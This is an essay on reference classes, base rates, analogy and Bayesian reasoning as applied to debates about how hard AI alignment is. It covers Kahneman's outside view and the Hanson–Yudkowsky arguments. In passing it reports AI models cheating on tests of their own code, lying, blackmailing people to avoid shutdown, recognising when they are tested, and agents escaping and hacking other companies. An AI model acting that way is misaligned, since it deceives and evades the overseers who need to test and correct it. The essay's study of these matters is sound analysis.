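# Reference Classes and Historical Analogies in Debates about AI Alignment

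## Precedents, reference classes and the question of how hard alignment is

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, including systems more capable than people, to pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists several failures in recent language models in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). One model habitually cheated on the tests of its own code, another lied a lot, and most would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. The larger dispute concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. By contrast,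 Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

Nobody can measure how hard it is to align a superintelligence, because none exists. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

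Researchers can roughly measure how well current models behave. At Anthropic, an auditing model puts a target model into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, to draw out bad behaviour, and a separate model judges the result. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available. By that measure, models improved a great deal over six months of 2025, and some fairly simple additions to training reduced one family of failures, including blackmail, to essentially zero.

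One would expect good alignment results today whether aligning superintelligence is easy or hard, so it is unclear how much they show about the later problem. Leike himself wrote that the field was still working "on easy mode", since people could read and understand what the models produced. His colleague Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that a person who can read a transcript and see what went wrong has ground truth, and can therefore fix the fault and check again. Once a system is doing things too complex for its overseers to follow, they can no longer do either.

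Safety test results are also getting harder to trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, describes AI behaviour that undermines control, including models' ability to tell when they are being tested, as a major practical challenge to safety testing. Leike's best guess was that this ability explained only a small part of Anthropic's progress, though he declined to speak for other companies' models.

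People don't agree on what would count as solving alignment. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith calls the usual standard hazy. From the literature, he first pictured an AI to which people would gladly give almost any amount of power, but he came to think this was the wrong standard. Someone who holds that standard will naturally compare alignment to harder problems than someone who wants a reliable research assistant.

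Governments and companies must make decisions about AI before strong evidence exists, and they risk either useless rules or serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Without that evidence, people look for precedents and reason from them.

### A late textbook

The vocabulary for this kind of reasoning comes from the study of more ordinary forecasts. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that after about a year of Friday meetings he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate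 had been as optimistic as the others', recalled that about 40% of such teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team discussed this for a few minutes and then carried on as before. The book took eight years, and the ministry that had wanted it never used it.

The slips of paper recorded an inside view, which is a forecast based on the details and causes of the present case, here the number of chapters in the outline and the time the first two had taken. Fox's recollections supplied an outside view, a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases rather than the details of the present one. The other teams made up a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the present one to estimate its odds from their outcomes. The 40% is a base rate, the share of cases in a reference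 class that had a given outcome.

Suppose that Fox had remembered only one earlier team, which took nine years. That team would be a precedent, a past case that someone offers as a guide to the present one. If Fox concluded that Kahneman's team would also need about nine years, he would be arguing by analogy, which means inferring something from one or a few past cases that share some features with the present case. Analogy is looser than a reference class, because a single case has no base rate. A colleague might object that the earlier team had lost its funding halfway through. This would be a disanalogy, a difference between the precedent and the present case that bears on the outcome, as a difference in the colour of the cover would not.

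Kahneman says that the accuracy of Fox's forecast was surely a fluke and that a quick survey of one man's memory falls short of scientific standards. He claims only that the outside view, with a well-chosen class, puts the forecaster in the right ballpark. The evidence from everyday tasks is more systematic. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* summarises a study in which Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had usually finished one day before the deadline.

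The idea predates its present name. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the research agency of the US Defense Department, distinguished an "internal" from an "external" approach to forecasting and explained why the internal approach tends to be optimistic. A building opens on time only if materials arrive on schedule, workers don't strike, the weather holds, and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but with twenty independent mishaps at a 5% chance each, the chance of avoiding all of them is only about 36%. People who study a plan closely tend to notice the individual risks but overlook their combined effect. Someone who asks how long such buildings usually take accounts for that effect without having to identify each risk, because past completion times already include the delays.

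Kahneman credits the labels "inside view" and "outside view" to Amos Tversky and himself. They appear early in print in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), an article on risk-taking in organisations that traced overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view and to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use the outside view for non-routine projects, as *From Nobel Prize to project management* recounts. People have since applied the terms to other contrasts, and EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that some now use "outside view" for any opinion that takes account of what others think. Here the term has its original sense, a forecast from a reference class.

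One passage in the 1977 report bears on superintelligence more directly than the textbook does. Kahneman and Tversky held that many prediction problems are "essentially unique", because the forecaster has little or no record of similar cases to consult. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Aligning a superintelligence looks like a problem of this kind. As a partial solution, they suggested predicting a quantity that can be compared across different cases. The costs of developing two unrelated technologies are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the projects overran their budgets may be quite comparable, since overruns reflect how realistic planners are, and planners are much the same everywhere. There are no past superintelligences to compare, but it is easy to collect a class of ambitious technical projects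 with announced deadlines, and AI companies have announced some deadlines of their own.

### Four questions

Much confusion in these arguments comes from people using history to answer different questions. A precedent can fit one question well and be irrelevant to another.

One question is how many people and years alignment needs, and whether ordinary research will be enough or someone must first have an idea that nobody has had yet. Most of the famous comparisons are about this question, including a well-known scale of difficulty by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which uses steam engines and the Apollo programme as markers.

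Whether alignment work will finish in time depends on how much of it there is, how fast researchers get through it and when superintelligence arrives. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), an essay that compares alignment with past projects by the years of labour they took, rates AI safety as harder than making steam engines safe and probably easier than Apollo. The essay's guess is that the field is 10% to 20% done, and it considers it very likely that the work will not finish in time. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, co-led by Leike, that would attempt to solve alignment for superintelligent systems in four years. The AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) discusses this effort. In January 2026, with about a year and a half left, Leike wrote that the problem looked increasingly solvable but remained unsolved. The record of projects that finished late is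 a closer precedent for judging that schedule than the steam engine is.

Researchers also disagree about whether people can survive early failures at alignment. For most of the 2010s, many thought they might have to get it right on the first try. Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, now holds that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", because new models cost so much and improve so smoothly that no single one will gain a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, OpenAI scrapped a model that it had planned to release around the start of October, after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. People survived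 both failures, but neither involved a superintelligence. The scrapped model supports Garriga-Alonso's view better than the escaped agents do, because testers caught the fault before release. OpenAI did not give even a partial account of the escapes until the end of July, and according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, the public learned in August that the events were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

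The likelihood of catastrophe depends on all of the above and on other factors, such as whether companies in a hurry will use the safety methods they have. Published estimates are hard to compare. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, but that covers more than extinction. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He describes the risk as very sensitive to how hard people try. If he is right, estimating the probability of catastrophe from the difficulty of past engineering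 problems also requires a judgement about how people will behave.

### Steam boilers and an open conjecture

An optimist about AI alignment might point out that early steam engines often exploded and killed people, but engineers kept working on the problem, and by about 1900 the engines were reasonably safe. The optimist concludes that dangerous technologies become safe through patient work, and that AI will too. A pessimist might reply with P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The computer scientist Stephen Cook framed the question 55 years ago, and it is still open even though very able people have worked on it since. The pessimist argues that some problems can't be solved through effort, and that alignment may be one of them.

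*How hard a problem is alignment* discusses both facts, and neither refutes the other. The optimist has shown that hard safety problems sometimes get solved, and the pessimist has shown that hard intellectual problems sometimes don't, but nobody had denied either point.

Each case bears on only some of the four questions. The boilers support the optimist on the kind of work involved and on whether failures are survivable, since an explosion killed only people nearby and others could investigate the cause. They support the pessimist on timing, because the essay dates the first ideas about steam power to around 1700, so safety took some two hundred years. P versus NP is a reason for pessimism about both the work and the time needed, but it has no bearing on whether failures are survivable, because a failed proof hurts nobody. Neither case supplies odds of catastrophe, since neither a boiler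 nor an open conjecture could have killed everyone.

Both sides' analogies also have weaknesses. The optimist's comparison with boilers is weaker because some AI models can tell when they are being tested, while a boiler behaves the same under inspection as on any other day. The pessimist compares alignment to P versus NP, which only a complete proof would settle. Leike argues that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves, and only need to build a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest.

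The more basic weakness is that each of them relies on a single case. Neither has counted how many dangerous technologies became safe, and how soon, or how many famous problems were solved within 55 years. Such counts would give them base rates, but they would probably still argue about whose reference class alignment belongs to. That argument is familiar enough in AI debates that participants call it "reference-class tennis".

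Several kinds of evidence bear on which side has the stronger case. Precedents from engineering and biology fit alignment better in some respects than in others. Psychologists have run experiments on how people choose the cases they argue from. Historians and forecasters have counted how past technologies and predictions turned out, and tournaments have scored forecasts against events. All of this evidence faces an older problem in probability theory, which is that the same case can belong to many classes, each with its own odds.

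## Why the same case can be given different odds

In 1866, the English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty by asking whether a man called John Smith would live another year. He supposed that 98 in 100 men aged thirty survive the year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. If Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer, all three figures are correct and apply to him. This is the reference class problem, and there is no agreed rule for choosing among the classes.

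Venn thought the problem was mild when one class contains the other, as humankind contains Englishmen. The narrower class resembles the individual more closely, so its average is a better guide, unless the class is too small for the average to be reliable. The problem is worse when the classes only overlap. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and asked whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. Both figures could be true whether nearly all English patients died there or nearly all recovered, so they don't settle the question. Venn admitted that in practice anyone would use the figure for people with tuberculosis. But that choice depends on medical knowledge that neither figure includes, namely that a man's lungs probably matter more to his health than his birthplace does.

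### The narrowest class

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed what became the classic rule of using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Thorn illustrates it in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* with a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, someone who knows only that Flint is a dog should put his chance of having fleas at 5%. If they also know that Flint is a dachshund and have a reliable figure for dachshunds, they should use that figure instead.

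The rule suits insurers, who have long records of ordinary lives, but even they can't apply it fully. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, imagine a customer called Alice and point out that a class of people identical to her in every way would be empty. The insurer has to include people who are only similar to her, for example in age, weight and medical history.

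A forecaster who narrows the class around superintelligence soon runs out of cases. There have been many difficult technical projects, but fewer involved anything dangerous, and only a handful, such as nuclear weapons, involved something that might kill most of humanity. Systems that can tell when someone is testing them are very recent, and there have been no superintelligences. Under Reichenbach's rule, the forecaster uses the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here is a broad one. Statistics from that class don't reflect test detection or superhuman ability, the features that make people worry about alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky would trust an outside view only where the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as the old ones resemble each other.

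Alignment is both a safety problem with a dangerous technology and an unsolved intellectual problem, and nobody has statistics for cases that are both. Reichenbach advised forming no judgement when no single class is narrowest. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, finds this too strict. Suppose that 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, and that Flint is both. With no other figures, it seems reasonable to put his chance of living to twelve between 40% and 60%. Thorn argues more generally that two conflicting classes can often still give an informative answer. For alignment, the range might be too wide to help. If 80% of dangerous technologies became safe and 10% of famous conjectures were settled within fifty years (both figures are invented), the chance of success would lie between 10% and 80%.

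The true answer can even fall outside the range of the base rates. Roth and Tolbert retell a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are Boy Scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he paid is 1% based on the whole crowd, 90% based on the scouts and 67% based on the Canadians. The counts show that he certainly paid, though Roth and Tolbert present the case as one where nothing settles which figure to use. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, which only Alfred is. This deduction requires exact counts, which nobody has for dangerous technologies and open problems.

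Reichenbach's rule is also open to abuse because, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg noticed in 1961, anyone can build a narrow class with whatever base rate they like. Thorn illustrates this with the class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, its statistics are excellent, and by its base rate Flint will almost certainly die young. The class is worthless because its members were chosen by their outcomes. A class of "transformative technologies" containing superintelligence, boilers, airliners and vaccines would have the same fault if whoever built it had left out the technologies that went badly.

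Courts face this problem too. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay about statistical evidence in disputes over toxic exposure, property values and drug smuggling, warns that statistics can be manipulated when no principle favours one category over another. It proposes borrowing the methods statisticians use to choose between rival models. Those methods need outcomes to check the models against, and so does Roth and Tolbert's solution. When two models make very different predictions about many people, those people form a new reference class. The outcomes for that class then show that at least one model was wrong and how to correct it, so two equally good models can't keep making very different predictions about large numbers of people. Roth and Tolbert are clear that this doesn't help with a single prediction, and whether the first superintelligence will do what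 its developers intend is a single prediction. There will be a series of outcomes to learn from only if Garriga-Alonso is right that people can fail at alignment many times and recover.

### Odds given what?

This problem may seem to be a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of cases in a class that turn out a certain way. If so, a forecaster who means something else by "probability" might avoid it.

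In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the other accounts face versions of the same problem. The classical account defines a probability as a share of equally possible outcomes, so someone must first decide how to divide up the possibilities. The logical account defines it as the support that evidence gives to a claim, which varies with the evidence one includes. The propensity account defines it as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, but a single event belongs to many kinds of set-up. Subjectivists take a probability to be a person's degree of belief. If they add that beliefs should follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. If they add nothing, 98% and 20% are equally acceptable opinions about John Smith. This avoids the problem but leaves no reason to let the number guide a decision. Hájek called accounts that avoid the problem this way "no-theory"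 theories of probability.

Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, comes to a similar conclusion about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan replies that the real difficulty remains deciding what objective considerations should shape the belief. Thorn is less persuaded by Hájek and thinks Hájek's scepticism rests on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. Thorn may be right about dogs and insurance, where a better rule could use plentiful statistics, but such a rule would not supply statistics about superintelligence.

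Hájek separated two problems that people often confuse. The metaphysical one is what John Smith's probability of survival really is, given that he belongs to several classes. Hájek's answer is that Smith has no unconditional probability of survival, because probability is always the probability of one thing given another, much as speed is always relative to something. Smith's chance of survival is 98% given that he is thirty and 20% given that he has cancer. These are answers to different questions, so they don't conflict, and the metaphysical problem disappears.

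Hájek conceded that the epistemological problem of which of these numbers to act on remains. An insurer has to charge Smith one premium. Similarly, the chance that a technology becomes safe given that it is dangerous, and the chance that a problem gets solved given that it has defeated able people for decades, can both be valid, but a government deciding whether to allow the training of a superintelligence has to rely on one of them or some combination. It should use the probability given everything it knows. But no past case matches everything it knows about superintelligence, so the number has to come from a judgement about which features matter, like the one Venn made when he went by the lungs.

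### What an analogy has to share

Philosophers have studied that kind of judgement most closely in arguments from a single case. John Maynard Keynes supplied some of the vocabulary in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse built an influential account with it in 1966, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recounts. The positive analogy consists of the features that the two cases are known to share. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, and the neutral analogy consists of features of the old case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one. The conclusion always starts out in the neutral analogy, because if people already knew whether it held in the new case they wouldn't need the argument. The optimist's comparison with steam boilers looks like this:

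| | Steam boilers | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Early boilers often failed, and engineers kept working on them | Early AI models misbehave, and researchers keep working on them |
| Negative analogy | A boiler behaves the same under inspection as in use | Some AI models can already tell when someone is testing them |
| Neutral analogy | People outlived each explosion and could study the cause | Nobody knows whether people would survive a comparable failure |
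| Conclusion | Boilers became reasonably safe | Superintelligence will become reasonably safe |

Odds based on a count of similarities depend on how one divides up the properties being compared. John Stuart Mill proposed roughly this method: if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the chance that they agree in another is 0.9. An advocate will list similarities where a critic lists differences, so the two will reach different odds. Some similarities also give no support to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as" among lines. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to think that lines of one length do.

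Hesse therefore required that the two cases share observable features, that those features be causally connected to the conclusion in the old case, and that no essential part of the old case be missing from the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers these conditions too strict in places, since mathematicians draw good analogies that don't involve causes. It also notes that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. A boiler's inability to recognise an inspector would hardly matter if the optimist wanted to show only that companies spend more on safety after accidents.

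In Paul Bartha's 2010 account of analogy, the arguer must first say what connected the shared features to the outcome in the old case. Bartha calls this connection the prior association. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would break it. In his geometric example, the square has the largest area among rectangles with a given perimeter, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a given surface area. To judge this analogy, one checks whether any assumption used in the proof about rectangles fails in three dimensions, regardless of how much a rectangle looks like a box.

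There is no proof for boilers, but the optimist can give a causal explanation. When a boiler burst, people worked out why, and engineers changed the design and tested the new one under pressure. A boiler that passed the test could be trusted in use. If that is what happened, boilers became safe because people survived the failures, could find the causes and had tests that predicted how a boiler would behave in use. The features in the table's top row were not enough by themselves, since a technology could fail often and have persistent engineers without anybody learning how to fix it.

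By Bartha's test, boilers are a fairly good precedent for today's models, because Anthropic's researchers reduced blackmail by its models through much the same process. Every part of that process is in doubt for superintelligence. Hubinger expects overseers to lose the ability to see what went wrong. Models that recognise a test may pass it and behave differently afterwards, and nobody knows whether anyone would survive a failure.

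Bartha claims only that a good analogy makes its conclusion plausible enough to investigate. Assigning that conclusion a probability also requires judging how strongly the historical outcome favours one view of alignment over another.

### The likelihood ratio of a boiler

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, answers that question. Call alignment easy if ordinary research will be enough, and hard if it won't. Then:

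odds of easy after the precedent = odds of easy before × P(outcome | easy) ÷ P(outcome | hard)

The last two terms make up the likelihood ratio. A precedent supports the optimist only to the extent that its outcome was more likely if alignment is easy than if it is hard. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and even a vivid precedent is not evidence for either side.

This looks odd at first, because the difficulty of alignment can't have affected boilers in the nineteenth century. The two can still both depend on something more general, such as whether patient repair usually makes dangerous technologies safe. Suppose this general claim has a 75% chance of being true if alignment is easy and a 25% chance if it is hard. Suppose also that boilers had a 90% chance of becoming safe if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. The calculation is then:

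- P(boilers become safe | easy) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80
- P(boilers become safe | hard) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60

The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.33. Someone who began at 50% that alignment is easy should move to 57%, and someone who began at 10% should move to about 13%. If the general claim had no bearing on alignment, both probabilities would be 0.70 and nobody should change their estimate. If boilers had kept exploding, the ratio would have been 0.20 ÷ 0.40, and the person at 50% should have dropped to 33%. On these numbers, the failure would have counted as more than twice as much evidence as the success, because boilers were fairly likely to become safe whether or not alignment is easy.

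More success stories help only up to a point. Ten independent technologies that all became safe would make the general claim almost certain. But for someone who started at 50%, alignment is easy in only 75% of the cases where the claim is true, so that person would end just below 75%, and a thousand more successes would not raise the figure above that. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) describes a similar limit in physics. Theory predicts that black holes give off a faint radiation that nobody can observe directly, so physicists look for its counterpart in laboratory systems governed by similar equations. In the paper's Bayesian analysis, each successful experiment raises confidence in the real effect, but under plausible starting assumptions even an extraordinarily large and varied set of experiments would not be conclusive.

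*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) is more skeptical. It holds that such experiments confirm only the account of the laboratory system, because nobody knows whether the theory behind the prediction describes black holes at all. The objection applies to the boiler calculation too. Its only link between boilers and AI was the 75% and 25% figures, which were assumptions that no evidence about boilers can check.

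Anyone with an opinion about alignment already knows that boilers became safe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia explains that a fact someone already knows can't raise a probability by the ordinary rule. One solution is to use precedents to set the starting odds, before considering the evidence about AI. Another is to use the ratio as a check, by asking what one would have expected of boilers without knowing how they turned out. The problem doesn't arise for a precedent the listener had never heard of, or for a new experiment on an AI model.

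### Three successes out of twenty

So far the listener has known about the precedents directly. In a debate, someone else usually picks them.

Suppose ten of twenty candidate precedents went well, and an advocate of optimism accurately describes three of those ten. Three precedents drawn at random would all be successes about 11% of the time (120 of 1,140 possible draws), so three out of three sounds impressive. A listener who mistook the advocate's cases for a random sample might apply Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. The listener would then conclude that such problems go well 80% of the time, although the true share is 50%.

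The likelihood ratio shows what went wrong. Suppose fifteen of the twenty went well in a favourable history, and only five did in an unfavourable one. A random draw of three would produce three successes about 40% of the time in the favourable history and less than 1% of the time in the unfavourable one, so three random successes would favour the first by about 45 to 1. But an advocate who goes looking for three successes will find them in either history, so both probabilities are 100% and the ratio is 1.

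The listener learns only that at least three of the twenty cases went well. If the listener had given each case an independent 50% chance of going well, the chance of at least three successes was 99.98% before hearing the examples. The pessimist is in the same position, with ten failures and 120 ways to choose three of them.

Yudkowsky described this situation in 2007 in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A clever arguer, hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond, says only true things about it, and the listener has to take into account what the arguer could have mentioned but didn't. In *The Bottom Line* he went further, saying that the conclusion such a person writes down is evidence only of which box's owner paid more. That is a little too strong for precedents. If only two of the twenty had gone well, the advocate could not have cited three, so a listener who had expected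 almost universal failure would learn something from the citation. The advocate doesn't have to be dishonest, since people may remember only the cases that suit them.

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a sender who knows several true anecdotes and chooses one to pass on to a receiver. Both understand that they may want different things. Even a small difference in what they want can lead the sender to choose extreme anecdotes. A receiver who reasons correctly allows for this, so the sender can't shift the receiver's beliefs on average, but the receiver may learn less. A receiver may therefore do better with a sender who wants the same things and knows few anecdotes than with one who knows many and has other aims. If the sender can commit to a selection rule in advance, the best rule is to send the most representative anecdote.

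An advocate in the alignment debate could make that kind of commitment by publishing the list of twenty cases before looking at the outcomes, then drawing three at random. If all three had gone well, the listener would have the 45-to-1 evidence that hand-picked cases can't provide. Someone would still have to decide which twenty cases to include.

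## The dispute over reference-class tennis

In *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a reference class for advanced AI. He complained that nearly everyone who wrote about the subject took an inside view and imagined in detail how it might happen. Hanson looked instead for earlier occasions when growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up, and he counted four: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago.

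Hanson estimates that animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each doubling time is between 57 and 267 times shorter than the one before it. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson's own forecast was a week to a month. Comparing doubling times follows Kahneman and Tversky's advice to find a quantity that unlike cases have in common. The weakness is that the comparison switches from the size of brains to the number of people to the output of an economy.

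Hanson drew a second forecast from the same cases, which matters more for alignment. He thought that those who started each new kind of growth gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than those who started the previous one. Fewer generations now pass in each doubling time, so the leaders have less time to pull ahead. People can copy a good idea, whereas earlier lineages could spread one only by displacing their rivals. Economies also depend on each other more, so Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe by industrialising first. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, and that no AI in a basement would take over the world. If so, people could probably survive an early failure at alignment, because the faulty system would be one among many.

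One commenter pointed out that neighbours could see how a farm or a factory worked and imitate it, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. Hanson's trend depends partly on copying getting easier, so this difference is directly relevant to his conclusion.

Hanson ended by advising readers to be wary of claims that AI was an exception to the pattern. He expected people to make such claims, as they had once claimed that the old rules didn't apply to internet companies.

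### Sleep, death and candles

The warning annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, enough that he replied the next day with a parable, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). It reworks a dialogue by Plato in which Socrates argues that the living come from the dead, just as waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so souls must exist in the underworld. In Yudkowsky's version, Plato has read the research on outside views. Whenever his opponent names a difference between death and sleep, Plato accuses him of making excuses, like a software manager who insists that this project won't be late because it has better programmers. The opponent asks why death isn't more like a candle that burns out and doesn't light again the next day. Plato answers that life self-evidently belongs to the class of cyclical processes.

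Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for some problems. If many people had attempted the same task and usually finished late, he would go by their record. If engineers understood every part of a new machine, he would trust their calculations over any record, because engineers had landed people on the Moon without statistics on previous landings. He put AI in a third group, where the process is new and nobody understands its parts well. He expected the outside view to fail for this group and the inside view to support only vague conclusions.

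Hanson replied that he had meant only that outside views deserve as much attention as inside views and usually get less. He saw no clear boundary beyond which comparisons become useless. He thought Yudkowsky underrated the social sciences, where researchers often make useful comparisons without a detailed account of the causes. Yudkowsky then listed four differences, any one of which he considered enough to invalidate the comparison with past growth: AI that fully redesigns itself, thought at the speed of transistors, manufacturing at the scale of molecules, and minds that can build other minds with chosen motives. Hanson replied to the first that economies have always been improving their own means of improvement.

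Yudkowsky set out his alternative that November in *The Weak Inside View* (2008). He distrusted extending any trend past a change in its causes. His example was Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles roughly every eighteen months to two years. He accepted extending the trend from 2008 to 2015. But human engineers thinking at human speed had produced it, and if minds a million times faster took over the work, he expected progress to speed up, though he would not say by how much.

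A reader disagreed, arguing that computers already helped to design chips and that each generation needed more of that help just to maintain the pace, because the easy improvements had already been made. The reader added that people who had bet against the trend in either direction had lost. Yudkowsky answered at length and then admitted that he didn't know how to take the disagreement any further. This is awkward for his position, because one of his complaints about rival reference classes was that they leave people with no way to settle a dispute, and arguing about causes hadn't settled this one either. He also couldn't think of a historical case in which a surface trend and a weak inside view had conflicted, so he had no record of which is usually right.

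Both men were less confident than the quarrel suggests. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth jumps didn't continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. He also thought the opening of his magazine article on the subject was too bold. The published version said he expected a discontinuity, while his last draft had said only that one might come. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, he called the past transitions a "useful if weak" basis for a starting estimate.

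### How the argument got its name

The phrase "reference class tennis" dates back at least to a comment by Yudkowsky on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, which the LessWrong contributor taw posted on 25 November 2009. The post was about disputed science and whether to class a scientific warning with other mainstream science or with past predictions of doom. Yudkowsky remarked on how many disputes "end in a game of reference class tennis". He suspected that people's beliefs come partly from intuition, and that they try to share an intuition by pointing to cases that look similar. taw replied that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view anyone can realistically expect.

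In January 2010 taw applied this to AI. Belief in a coming singularity, taw argued, belongs with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and those have a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky's answer, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), set the rival classes side by side:

| Who | Reference class | What it predicts for AI |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Nothing much happens |
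| Hanson | Lasting jumps in the rate of growth | The whole economy speeds up |
| Yudkowsky, if forced to choose | The origin of life and the start of human design | A break that makes cautious forecasts look foolish |

Yudkowsky wrote that whichever of these outcomes came true, people could say afterwards that AI had resembled the corresponding reference class all along. He preferred not to argue over which class AI belonged to.

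Yudkowsky contrasted all three with a forecast about homework. A student planned to finish the last three assignments nine or ten days early, finished them one or two days early, and now plans to finish the next one eight days early. Anyone who knows this record will expect the student to finish about a day before the deadline. The new assignment is as similar to the past ones as they are to one another, and the same habits produce all of them. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He didn't think four growth transitions and an AI came from the same barrel. He objected most to the suggestion that people who went on to discuss how such an AI would work were showing off.

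Hanson thought this unfair, since he had spent years discussing exactly that with Yudkowsky. He agreed that inside and outside views form a continuum, but said the real issue was how well grounded each side's concepts were.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people often succeed in forecasting twenty years ahead by picking a reference class. A commenter offered two counterexamples. People expected shortages of coal in the 1890s and of food in the 1960s to stop economic growth, but anyone who ignored the details and looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected growth of 2–3% a year to continue. Yudkowsky called these good examples, though perhaps cherry-picked, and countered with powered flight, nuclear weapons, the Moon landing and the internet. The commenter replied that none of those had changed the rate of growth. Both were right, but about different kinds of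 question, and alignment raises both kinds. A forecaster could ignore the atomic bomb when predicting growth after 1945, but not when predicting how many people a war could kill.

### Google Maps

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of Yudkowsky's institute. One of his suggestions was that advanced AI might be a tool that gives advice and leaves the action to people. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky took this as an appeal to the class of technologies that advise their users, and in the discussion that followed he gave three marks by which to recognise reference-class tennis:

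- There are many possible classes, and each person has a different favourite.
- The new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, if they form a natural group at all and nobody picked them for their outcomes.
- The person citing the class does so in a way that discourages further argument, for instance by saying that it always happens like that.

Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky's argument obviously had many rival reference classes. He also thought that a powerful AI differed from Google Maps and the review site Yelp far more than they differed from each other, though he called this a legitimate point of dispute. He found only small and forgivable traces of shutting down argument. He contrasted the exchange with his talks with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was more favorable to AI that only answers questions. They could discuss how a particular design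 would behave without claiming that all technology develops the same way.

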